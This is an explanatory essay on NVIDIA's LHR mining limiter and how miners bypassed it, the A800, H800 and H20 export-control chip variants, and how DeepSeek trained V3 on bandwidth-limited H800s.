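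NVIDIA also had commercial reasons to separate the two groups of customers. After the previous mining boom, miners had sold their used cards to gamers, which hurt NVIDIA's sales of new ones. On the day it announced the limiter, NVIDIA introduced the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), a line of cards without display outputs that miners could not later sell to gamers. The loss of that resale market gave miners a reason to avoid the cards, and the first models were also not very good at mining. The fastest, the 90HX, reached 86 MH/s using 320 watts, while an RTX 3080 reached 98 MH/s using 224 watts.

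LHR was one of the assurances about mining that NVIDIA gave to investors as well as customers. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA’s Crypto Calamity* (2022) describes the company's trouble with the US Securities and Exchange Commission over what it had told investors about its sales to miners.

### What NVIDIA disclosed about the design

NVIDIA said that the driver detected "specific attributes" of the Ethereum algorithm and then cut the hash rate by around 50 percent, but it did not say what those attributes were. Ducklin cited reports that the driver looked for Ethash's unusual pattern of memory reads, which no Ethereum miner can avoid. TechPowerUp (2021) reported that early RTX 3060 cards started at about 40 MH/s and then slowed to the limit. This fits the explanation, since the driver may have needed to monitor a program for a while before recognising it.

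NVIDIA told PC Gamer that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS prevented miners from removing the limiter by editing the driver, as they could have with an ordinary driver check (*Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*). The company first said that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter, but later narrowed this to "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver."

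NVIDIA never explained the handshake in detail. According to *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021), the handshake relied on signature checks for the BIOS and the driver. The signatures protected the limiter's code, but they could not guarantee that the code would recognise every mining program. Before the launch, Tom's Hardware suggested that someone might disguise mining so that the GPU wouldn't detect it, and predicted that any workaround would come too late to matter.

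NVIDIA did not apply the limiter to cards it had already sold. Their owners could have kept using an older driver without it, so adding the limiter to new drivers would have achieved little.

### NVIDIA releases a driver without the limiter

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. Over the next few weeks, miners reported several supposed hacks. Some turned out to involve Ravencoin, a different cryptocurrency, as Tyson (2021) noted in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*.

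The limiter's first real failure was NVIDIA's own mistake. In the second week of March, NVIDIA released driver 470.05 to developers and to people who test early versions of Windows. The driver lacked part of the limiter, and Notebookcheck reported that it raised the RTX 3060's mining rate from 25 MH/s to between 45 and 50 MH/s. NVIDIA said it had accidentally included code meant for internal development, and it withdrew the driver.

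Withdrawing the driver could not undo the mistake, because many people already had copies they could pass on. Cards accepted those copies because the driver carried NVIDIA's genuine signature, and it had no expiry date. Smith pointed out that the damage could have been worse, because the driver was for Windows and industrial miners preferred Linux. The driver also still made some other checks, such as whether a card had only a narrow PCIe connection to the computer, which miners often use to attach many cards to one machine.

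NVIDIA could still protect cards it had not yet made. On 29 April, it released driver 466.27 with an updated limiter, and NVIDIA stated that RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May would require it. Despite its lower number, this driver was newer than 470.05. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, made an educated guess at how the requirement worked:

1. NVIDIA blew one or more fuses in the new chips so that they would reject an older BIOS.
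2. The newer BIOS rejected older drivers, including 470.05.
3. The newer driver enforced the mining limit.

This would be a form of rollback protection. NVIDIA did not confirm the details, but the limiter did work on the revised cards. In a test that TechPowerUp reported on 28 May, one ran at about 21 MH/s from the beginning, whereas the earlier cards had briefly run faster at first.

On 18 May, NVIDIA extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, RTX 3070 and RTX 3060 Ti cards, which would start shipping later that month. Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* promised an "LHR" label on the box and in shop listings, because these models had originally been sold without the limiter. The revised RTX 3060 got no new label.

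### From 50 to 100 percent

In August 2021, the mining program NBMiner raised LHR cards from 50 percent of their full mining speed to between 68 and 70 percent, according to btarunr's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs*. It was one of the first public programs to do so, although private groups of miners had already claimed to have similar programs. Notebookcheck reported that it worked with NVIDIA's existing drivers on Windows and Linux. The handshake did not prevent this because miners changed only their own program.

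Other developers found a use for the remaining 30 percent of a card's capacity, which the limiter blocked from mining Ethereum. The program T-Rex used it to mine a second currency at the same time.

NiceHash, which makes mining software and runs a mining platform, announced a full unlock on 7 May 2022, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported the next day. This was just over 14 months after the launch of the RTX 3060 and almost a year after the first cards with an LHR label. The unlock came as part of NiceHash's own mining program and at first worked only on Windows. Mann (2022), in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, assumed that the company kept its method secret to make it harder for NVIDIA to respond.

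Two cards from early 2022, the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB version of the RTX 3080, had a newer version of the limiter, LHRv3, which mining software could not bypass at first. NiceHash soon brought them to 90 percent of their full mining speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022), and a reader pointed out that NBMiner had done the same more than a week earlier.

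The table shows Ethereum mining speeds in MH/s. The first column is half of each card's full speed. The August 2021 figures come from the hardware site Wccftech. The 2022 figures are NiceHash's guidance for tuned cards, except for the two LHRv3 cards, where they are Tom's Hardware's estimates.

| Card | Limited to 50 percent | August 2021 | May 2022 | Share restored by May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
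| RTX 3050 | 17 | Not yet on sale | 30 | 90% |
| RTX 3060 | 25 | No figure | 50 | 100% |
| RTX 3060 Ti | 30 | 40 | 60 | 100% |
| RTX 3070 | 30 | No figure | 60 | 100% |
| RTX 3070 Ti | 40 | 50 | 81 | 100% |
| RTX 3080, 10 GB | 49 | No figure | 98 | 100% |
| RTX 3080, 12 GB | 58 | Not yet on sale | 104 | 90% |
| RTX 3080 Ti | 60 | 80 | 120 | 100% |

Independent tests confirmed the full unlock, though at somewhat lower speeds. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports that an RTX 3080 Ti's hash rate rose from 77 MH/s to between 108 and 110. The site didn't try for 120 because the card's memory had already reached 108 °C. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* cites another test in which the same model reached 117 MH/s, and mentions a few RTX 3060 owners who saw no improvement.

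Criminals took advantage of the demand. A couple of months before NiceHash's announcement, someone released a tool that promised to restore full speed but turned out to be malware, as Cibean recalled in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*.

### The Lapsus$ theft

In February 2022, a loosely organised hacking group called Lapsus$, whose members included teenagers, broke into NVIDIA's network. NVIDIA became aware of the attack on 23 February. It confirmed that the intruders had taken employees' login details and some of its proprietary information, according to The Daily Swig's *Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers* (2022). The group said it had taken one terabyte of data.

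Lapsus$ then demanded that NVIDIA update the firmware of all RTX 30 cards to remove LHR, and threatened to leak a folder of hardware secrets if the company refused. It later demanded that NVIDIA also make its drivers open source. PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter* (2022) reports that the group claimed to have "everything about falcon". Because Falcon starts the GPU's firmware checks, such files could have helped someone study far more than the mining limiter.

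The group also appeared to be selling a bypass for the second version of LHR, but nobody confirmed that it worked. *Ransomware with a difference* (Ducklin, 2022) points out that the group's demand undermined its sales pitch, since nobody would pay for a bypass if NVIDIA removed the limiter for everyone. NVIDIA did not give in, and the limiter was still in place when NiceHash announced its unlock ten weeks after NVIDIA discovered the theft.

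No public evidence links the theft to that unlock. The timing suggests a connection, and NiceHash's secrecy about its method makes one hard to rule out. But developers had already reached 70 percent six months before the theft, with no known use of stolen files. PC Gamer thought that Lapsus$ had never published its supposed bypass, because the police appeared to have arrested its members first.

### Ethereum gives up mining

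On 15 September 2022, Ethereum replaced mining with a system in which people confirm new blocks after locking up some of the currency as a deposit. The change, called the Merge, removed the main reason to mine with a GPU. The closest substitute was Ethereum Classic, which split from Ethereum in 2016 and still used almost the same algorithm. One unit was worth about $24 that October, compared with $1,328 for Ethereum. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) estimated that a miner would need about 600 MH/s from 300 watts to come close to breaking even. An unlocked RTX 3080 Ti could deliver at most about a fifth of that.

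NVIDIA removed the limiter about a month after the Merge, with driver 522.25. The release notes did not mention it, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022), and owners discovered the change themselves. PC Gamer confirmed it by mining Ethereum Classic on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose hash rate rose from 75 MH/s with an older driver to 103 MH/s with the new one. NVIDIA could therefore lift the limit with software alone, even on cards that may have had special fuses for LHR.

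TechPowerUp suggested that NVIDIA wanted to clear its stock of RTX 30 cards. PC Gamer argued, more convincingly, that few miners were left to buy the cards and that the code no longer served any purpose.

### Whether it helped gamers

LHR worked better than its reputation suggests. Almost 16 months passed between the first labelled cards and the Merge, and for the first 11 months miners had no public way to restore full Ethereum mining speed on most of them. By the time NiceHash released one, an RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day and needed nearly a year to pay for itself, with the Merge only months away. The prediction that a workaround would come too late was therefore roughly right for the full unlock, but wrong for the first RTX 3060 cards, which Windows users could run at full speed within about three weeks of launch.

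The 70 percent stage, however, began after only about three months, and a miner who used the rest of the card for a second currency may have lost much less than 30 percent of the income. For much of the time it was in use, the limiter may have reduced mining income modestly rather than by half.

There is little sign that LHR made cards cheaper or easier to find. Card prices had been falling since at least the beginning of 2022, according to The Block, but Mann wrote in May that high-end models were only just returning to their list prices. That was a year after NVIDIA had extended the limiter to most of its range. Prices and supply kept improving after the unlock, when LHR was at its weakest. If the limiter had been holding prices down, one would expect the opposite. The improvement fits much better with TechPowerUp's view that the crash in cryptocurrency prices and the Merge ended the shortage.

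Miners were dismissive of the limiter. One with about 95 GPUs, some of them LHR models, agreed that it worked as advertised but thought it pointless, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA’s Lite Hash Rate Limiter Is Pointless, Cryptocurrency Miners Say*. Another told reporters that they had bought LHR cards because resellers had taken everything else, and NiceHash said that the limiter "did not discourage miners at all", as Notebookcheck reported. These statements deserve some scepticism because miners who had decided against LHR cards had less reason to complain about them, and NiceHash makes its money from mining.

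Miners could also avoid the limiter by buying an RTX 3090, which NVIDIA never limited, or an older card, or by mining a different currency. A commenter on btarunr's article wrote that everyone in their mining group who got an LHR card used it for other currencies, such as Ravencoin. When a miner bought an unrestricted card instead of an LHR one, a gamer might get the LHR card but lose the chance to buy the unrestricted one.

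Nobody can say how many cards LHR saved for gamers, because NVIDIA did not know how many miners bought, as its finance chief, Colette Kress, admitted in remarks reported by ForkLog. The limiter probably diverted some cards from miners in 2021, when it was strongest and the shortage was severe, but the effect was too small to distinguish from the effect of swings in Ethereum's price.

### Recognising a forbidden program

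A limit on the whole chip is simpler because it doesn't depend on what the owner is doing. When NVIDIA fuses off a core, no program can use it, even if the program is modified. LHR, by contrast, had to infer a program's purpose from its behaviour. Offline licensing, which Petrie compares with LHR, would not have to infer purpose if each licence covered a set amount of use of any kind.

Billy Tallis, in a comment on Smith and Cutress's article, contrasted the limiter with the lock that stops owners from overclocking Intel's cheaper processors. Intel's lock works because a chip can easily measure its own clock speed. Tallis argued that NVIDIA could build a secure lock too, but would struggle to work out when to lock it, a task Tallis compared to building an antivirus engine into the driver.

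Ethereum mining was a very easy target for NVIDIA's limiter because its memory reads were distinctive. Another reader noted that Ethereum's developers also could not change the algorithm without splitting the currency in two. Developers of most other programs can rewrite them whenever they like.

Developers of mining software could see from the hash rate whether the limiter had detected their program. They could change the program and test it again as often as they liked without NVIDIA knowing. NVIDIA could respond with a new driver, but miners did not have to install it on cards they already owned, and Tom's Hardware expected them to stay on the drivers that suited them.

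A stricter detector would have caught more miners but also slowed more programs that weren't mining. LHR seems to have handled this tradeoff well. In October 2021, the computer builder Puget Systems compared two nearly identical RTX 3070 cards, one with LHR and one without, in six programs for video editing, 3D rendering and making maps or models from photographs. The LHR card lost no speed in any of them and was slightly faster, probably by chance. But most of these programs don't resemble mining, and scientific software that reads a huge table in random order would have been a harder test.

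NVIDIA may have limited mining to half speed, rather than something slower, because its detector could mistake other programs for mining. A moderator on TechPowerUp's forum asked why NVIDIA had not cut mining to 10 percent of full speed, which would have deterred far more miners, and guessed that the detector relied on rules of thumb that might affect other work. Users could tolerate a program wrongly slowed to half speed more easily than one slowed to a tenth, which would be close to useless.

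Indirect clues have the same weakness. Besides the narrow PCIe connection, Smith mentioned that the driver checked for cards without a monitor. Many miners run cards this way, but so do studios that render films on racks of machines. Miners can also change how they connect their cards, at some cost, without changing what they compute.

NVIDIA put a blunter limit on the CMP 170HX, a mining card that it apparently did not want people to use for other work. It kept the memory fast but sharply reduced the speed of floating-point arithmetic, so the limit worked without identifying which program was running. However, *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) found that programs could recover part of the lost FP32 speed by avoiding the fused multiply-add instruction.

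## The A800 and H800: reduced links between chips

NVIDIA limited its gaming and mining cards for commercial reasons, but it limited the A800 because US law would otherwise have kept the chip out of China. The A800 is an export variant, a version of a chip with specifications reduced to fall below an export-control threshold. It went on sale in November 2022 and is based on the A100, then one of the leading AI chips, but exchanges data with other GPUs more slowly. The H800, a similar variant of the newer H100, followed in March 2023. Its buyers included Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's largest internet companies.

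This changed who wanted what. The US government wanted the limit, while NVIDIA wanted to sell the best chip the law allowed.

### The October 2022 test

In late August 2022, NVIDIA and AMD announced that the US government had restricted exports of their advanced chips, including the A100. A general rule followed on 7 October, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau, which belongs to the US Department of Commerce, wanted to keep China from using advanced chips to design weapons, modernise its military and monitor its population. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met both of these conditions:

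- **Computing power.** Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits per operation, was at least 4,800.
- **Transfer rate.** It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, adding up both directions and all connections except those to memory.

The bureau would normally refuse the licence. It relied on the highest figures that the manufacturer advertised.

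The transfer rate matters because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The condition also exempted powerful gaming cards such as the RTX 4090, which have no fast links to other GPUs.

The A100 barely met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a computing power of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its NVLink connections carry exactly 600 GB/s. NVIDIA only had to get below one of the two thresholds, and it chose the transfer rate. According to Lenovo's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a guide to the cards the company sold in China, the A800's only difference from the A100 is that its NVLink runs at 400 GB/s, so its computing power is still 4,992.

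The A800 reaches only 464 GB/s, even including the 64 GB/s from its PCIe connection. NVIDIA could have kept two more links and stayed below 600 GB/s. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* raises the possibility that the company was saving the difference for a faster model the next year.

### Fewer links on the same silicon

An NVLink connection consists of several links, each of which carries 50 GB/s in total, or 25 GB/s in each direction. NVIDIA's guide to Fabric Manager, the software that sets up the connections between GPUs in a server, describes the arrangement in eight-GPU servers. Each A100 has two links to each of six switch chips, for a total of 12. Each H100 has four links to each of two switch chips and five links to each of two others, for a total of 18.

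The guide gives almost the same instructions for A800 servers as for A100 servers, but notes that the number of links differs. For the H800, it notes only that the number might differ. It doesn't give either number, but dividing each chip's total rate by 50 GB/s per link gives eight links.

| Chip (server version) | Computing power (threshold 4,800) | NVLink rate (threshold 600 GB/s) | Number of links |
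|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 12 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 8 (calculated) |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 18 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 8 (calculated) |

NVIDIA could also have kept all the links and slowed each one to 33 GB/s on the A800 or 22 GB/s on the H800. Judging by the guide's wording, NVIDIA probably didn't do this on the A800 but may have on the H800.

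The A800 is almost certainly an A100 with some links disabled, rather than a new design. NVIDIA said the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022. Even if NVIDIA meant its own financial quarter, which ended on 30 October, production began within about two months of the August restrictions, and designing and manufacturing a new chip takes far longer. An analyst quoted by HotHardware also thought the A800 looked like a repackaged A100.

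### Whether fuses enforce the limit

When NVIDIA announced the A800, a spokesperson said that it met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it" (Euronews, 2022). The wording closely matches the rule, which covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden transfer rate, so the statement concerned the chip's legal status as well as its engineering.

NVIDIA has documented the lower speed and, for the A800, the reduced number of links, but it does not seem to have explained what keeps the other links off. It most likely used fuses, as it already did to fix the number of active cores on its gaming cards. The rule also gave NVIDIA a legal reason to make the change permanent. If NVIDIA could restore the links with a firmware update, the government could have argued that the chip was "programmable to have" them.

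But signed firmware could also enforce the limit by protecting a stored NVLink setting, as it can on NVIDIA's more recent data-centre chips. Either method would be much harder to bypass than the driver-based limit on direct transfers between GeForce cards.

HotHardware guessed that NVIDIA had used an "LHR-like" lock, but the comparison with the mining limiter is misleading. A chip with only eight working links exchanges data with other chips more slowly whatever program it runs, so disguising a program would not get around the limit.

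Anyone who managed to reactivate the links on the chip would also need a circuit board that connects them to the switches. It is unclear whether the boards in A800 and H800 servers have that wiring.

The best evidence about what a skilled owner could do comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which had more than 2,000 H800s and engineers who programmed them at a very low level. In 2025, it still described the links between its chips as running at 400 GB/s. This suggests that restoring the links to full speed was impossible, or at least harder than working within the limit. It doesn't rule out that someone else succeeded, because a Chinese company that had turned its H800s into H100s would have had good reason to keep quiet.

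### Was the H800 cut to 300 or 400 GB/s?

Early reports wrongly gave the H800's transfer rate as 300 GB/s. NVIDIA refused to disclose the exact differences from the H100, according to Data Center Dynamics, so journalists relied on a source in the Chinese chip industry. The source told Reuters that NVIDIA had cut the rate to about half. Tom's Hardware took this to mean 300 GB/s, and TechPowerUp compared that figure with the 600 GB/s of the H100's PCIe version.

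The source was probably describing the server version, and the journalists seem to have halved the wrong number. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that the server version's rate fell from 900 to 400 GB/s, or 44 percent of the original. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H800 PCIe Gen5 GPUs* also gives 400 GB/s for the PCIe card, but that is two-thirds of the card's original 600.

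NVIDIA also reduced the H800's FP64 speed, which it had not done with the A800. The H800 PCIe card reaches 0.8 teraflops in FP64 and 51 in FP32, a ratio of 1:64, the same as GeForce cards. The H100's ratio is 1:2.

DeepSeek's engineers attribute both the H800's slower links and its lower FP64 speed to regulation, but the test for chips had no separate threshold for FP64. The FP64 cut was more likely a response to another part of the October 2022 rule, which restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers and defined those supercomputers partly by their FP64 speed. The cut would have made the H800 unsuitable for many physicists, but not for AI companies.

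### How much slower links matter

Tom's Hardware expected the lower transfer rate to cause a "significant performance hit" in AI training. The size of the slowdown depends on how much time a program spends moving data between chips and whether the chips can do other work during the transfers.

Suppose an H100 spends a share *s* of its time exchanging data over NVLink and does no calculations during the exchanges. On an H800, the exchanges take 900/400 = 2.25 times as long and everything else takes the same time, so the whole job takes (1 − *s*) + 2.25*s* = 1 + 1.25*s* times as long. The job takes 12.5 percent longer if *s* is 10 percent, and 50 percent longer if *s* is 40 percent. The A800's links are two-thirds as fast as the A100's, so for the same values of *s* its jobs take 5 and 20 percent longer.

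A programmer can reduce the delay by having the chips send less data, or hide it by having them calculate while the data is moving, and DeepSeek did both. If the calculation takes at least as long as the transfer, the slower links add no time.

### How DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models at the time.

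V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 parts called experts, and each token goes to eight of them, plus one more expert that handles every token. This saves a lot of computing power but requires a lot of communication. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so tokens constantly had to travel between servers and back. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating.

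DeepSeek first decided to train without tensor parallelism, because splitting every layer across GPUs is inefficient over slow NVLink connections. Instead, it gave different layers to different groups of GPUs, with each group passing its results to the next.

Tensor parallelism also spreads a layer's memory needs over several GPUs, so without it DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways. It discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them later, and moved some data to the servers' ordinary memory. DeepSeek still used tensor parallelism for parts of the work of running the finished model, where it shortens the wait for each token.

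DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe that lets GPUs calculate and communicate at the same time. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to correct its parameters. DualPipe pairs a piece of one pass with a piece of the other. While the GPU calculates for the first piece, it sends and receives data for the second, and then they swap. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, all the communication within each pair can happen during calculation. However, the GPUs have to store two copies of the model's parameters.

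**Sending each token to at most four servers.** The servers exchange data over InfiniBand, a type of fast network. It carries 50 GB/s per GPU in each direction, while NVLink on the H800 carries 200, of which programs can actually use about 160. DeepSeek therefore designed the model to use the slower network as little as possible:

1. The model chooses a token's eight experts from no more than four servers.
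2. The GPU that holds the token sends it over InfiniBand once to each of those servers, even if several of the chosen experts are there.
3. The GPU that receives the token forwards it over NVLink to the GPUs that hold the experts.
4. The results return by the same route, and the GPUs add them up along the way.

DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which halved the amount of data in that step.

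The reduced NVLink had spare capacity under this design. In the time InfiniBand takes to deliver a token to one server, NVLink can forward it to 160/50 = 3.2 experts. With four servers, that allows almost 13 experts per token, more than the eight V3 uses. The bottleneck in DeepSeek's model was the network between servers, which the faster NVLink on the A100 and H100 would not have sped up.

Managing the traffic between chips takes processing power. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 blocks of processors for communication. It programmed them partly in PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language, so that they would interfere less with the calculations on the other 112.

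Each server had eight InfiniBand cards, one per GPU, each with a speed of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. Zhao and colleagues describe the cards as compensation for the slower NVLink, but they made up for only a small part of the 250 GB/s that each H800 had lost in each direction. NVIDIA's own H100 servers come with the same number of cards at the same speed, so the cards weren't an extra expense caused by the export rule.

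### What the workaround cost

The clearest loss is the 20 blocks reserved for communication, which make up 15 percent of the chip. DeepSeek complained that the tensor cores in these blocks sat almost idle, and asked chip makers to build separate hardware for this work.

The company reported that the whole training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The reserved blocks account for about $850,000 of that. Only part of this amount is due to the export rule, because tokens would have had to travel between servers on H100s too.

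The GPUs were also idle for about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step, mostly because the training pipeline takes time to fill and empty. Overall, they performed 432 trillion useful operations per second, which Zhao and colleagues calculate as 43.7 percent of the chip's maximum speed with 16-bit numbers. That percentage somewhat overstates the system's efficiency, because much of the calculation used 8-bit numbers, for which the maximum speed is twice as high.

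DeepSeek did not publish a comparison with H100s, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the lost time was due to NVLink. The H800 was still a very capable training chip, since each one did more useful work than an A100 could at its theoretical maximum of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

The extra engineering time is even harder to estimate. DeepSeek wrote its training software from scratch, and its $5.576 million figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Some attempts failed. For example, the engineers invented a more compact number format for sending data but dropped it because converting the numbers could add 50 to 100 percent to the communication time.

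Not all of this work was a response to the export rule. DualPipe reduces idle time even when there is little communication between chips, and 8-bit arithmetic saves money on any chip that supports it. DeepSeek published its communication software, so other H800 owners could reuse it for free, as with the patches for GeForce drivers.

Running a large model for users depends more on the links. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast V3 could generate text if communication were the only constraint. With InfiniBand at 50 GB/s per GPU, the maximum is 67 tokens per second for each user. With NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs by NVLink at 900 GB/s in each direction, it is about 1,200. The same formula gives about 270 for such a system with the H800's 200 GB/s in each direction. Real systems fall short of these theoretical limits, but the figures suggest that a total cap of 400 GB/s would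 limit performance more today than it did in 2023, when NVLink usually connected only eight GPUs.

### Why the government dropped the interconnect test

The bureau dropped the transfer rate condition in October 2023, about a year after introducing it and long before DeepSeek released V3. Any data-centre chip with a computing power of 4,800 or more then needed a licence, regardless of its transfer rate.

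The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it had learned from studying the first year of the controls that some chips they did not cover offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It did not name the A800 and H800 in that passage, but they fit the description well. A summary by the bureau also cited public comments and recent technological developments.

In reply to one comment, the bureau says it is keeping the transfer rate as a parameter, but the new thresholds don't include one and, according to the document's summary, the bureau removed it. The reply appears to be a mistake.

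Under the 2022 test, a manufacturer could avoid the licence requirement by reducing either a chip's computing power or its transfer rate. NVIDIA reduced the transfer rate, which its customers would miss less. Under the new rule, it had to reduce computing power to sell a data-centre chip in China without a licence. The bureau also added a second threshold, for computing power relative to the chip's size, so that buyers couldn't get around the rule by combining many smaller chips.

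The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but on 24 October NVIDIA disclosed that the government had applied it immediately to the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S (Fortune, 2023). The L40S has no NVLink, so the old test could not have covered it. NVIDIA had been hurrying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the deadline. The A800 had been on sale in China for less than a year and the H800 for about seven months. The new rule did not affect chips that customers already had.

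The bureau was also worried that Chinese companies could avoid the A800's reduced links by using an A100 or H100 instead. It cited reports that they were buying these restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad that contained them.

### What DeepSeek's success says about export controls

V3 became a central example in the debate over US export controls. Opponents could point out that a Chinese company had matched leading American models using chips the US had deliberately weakened and less than $6 million in computing time. On this view, the controls failed to hold China back and pushed its engineers to become more efficient.

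DeepSeek's V3 is good evidence that the 2022 threshold was badly chosen. DeepSeek needed a lot of computing power, and the H800 matched the H100's computing power for AI. The US had restricted fast links between chips, which skilled programmers could largely do without. It had reached a similar conclusion 14 months before V3 appeared.

DeepSeek's success with the H800 is much weaker evidence against limits on computing power or the number of chips than against limits on links. NVIDIA could legally sell H800s in China until October 2023, so DeepSeek didn't have to smuggle them or break a lock. Rewriting a program can hide the time data spends in transit, but the chips still have to do the calculations. More efficient methods can reduce the calculations needed, as DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design did, but American companies with more chips can use those methods too.

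Zhao and other DeepSeek engineers designed a network that could connect 16,384 GPUs, but they reported that the company installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints." They didn't specify which constraints, though US export rules are the obvious candidate.

The two sides mainly disagree about what DeepSeek would have done with more and better chips. The controls held the company back little if V3 was already about as good as its methods allowed, but a great deal if a system eight times as large would have produced a much better model. In the second case, V3's success makes the loss hard to see. V3 isn't enough to show which is true, because DeepSeek never trained the larger model.

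## Export chips with reduced computing power

NVIDIA kept the A800 and H800 legal by slowing the links between chips, but from October 2023 it had to reduce the computing power of its export chips instead. It did this with the H20 for Chinese data centres and two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 D and RTX 5090 D.

### How the rule measures computing power

The main measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies speed by bit length, as the 2022 test did. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second both give a TPP of 4,800.

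The speeds used to calculate TPP exclude sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles advertised speeds. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, so its TPP is 1,979 ÷ 2 × 16, or about 15,800.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 mm² and a density of about 19. If NVIDIA divided the design into four smaller chips, each would have a TPP of just under 4,000, below the main threshold of 4,800. But each would still have a density of about 19, so it would need a licence.

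For data-centre chips sold to China, the October 2023 thresholds work like this:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice to the bureau |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to the bureau |
| Anything lower | | None under this rule |

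After receiving a notice, the bureau has 25 days to decide whether to demand a licence.

Export rules are looser for chips that the manufacturer does not design or market for data centres. These chips are exempt below a TPP of 4,800, whatever their performance density, and need only advance notice above it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) clarified that a notice must include documents showing what the chip is designed for and how it is marketed. NVIDIA bans the use of GeForce cards in data centres, which probably helps it show that they are not designed or marketed for that use.

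### The H20's narrow margins

The H20 is a cut-down H100 that narrowly avoids the notice requirement. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Its TPP is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold. Its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2.

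| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | About 15,800 | 2,368 | About 15,800 |
| Performance density | 19 | 2.9 | 19 |
| FP32, teraflops | 67 | 44 | 67 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| NVLink rate, GB/s | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The figures for the H200, a later chip with the same computing power as the H100 and more memory, come from NVIDIA.

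Large chips with many disabled parts pass the density test more easily, because the area includes circuits the manufacturer has switched off. Mujtaba reports that the H20 has 78 of the full design's 144 blocks of processors active. If NVIDIA had made a new chip with only those 78 blocks, and the area had shrunk in proportion, the density would have been about 5.4. That chip would have needed advance notice despite being no faster.

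### How NVIDIA slowed it

NVIDIA has not explained how it reduced the H20's speed. The number of active blocks comes from a result on Geekbench, a benchmark program. A prospective buyer on NVIDIA's forum (12150073, *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*) could not find an official data sheet, and a reply suggested contacting the sales team.

The H20 has 59 percent as many active blocks as the server version of the H100, which has 132. Its published FP32 speed is 66 percent of the H100's, which fits that number of blocks running at a slightly higher clock speed. But its published 16-bit speed for AI is only 15 percent of the H100's, so NVIDIA must have restricted the tensor cores separately, to roughly a quarter of their normal speed in each active block. A lower clock speed can't explain this because it would have slowed FP32 as well. NVIDIA could have disabled some of the tensor cores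 with fuses or slowed them all through firmware.

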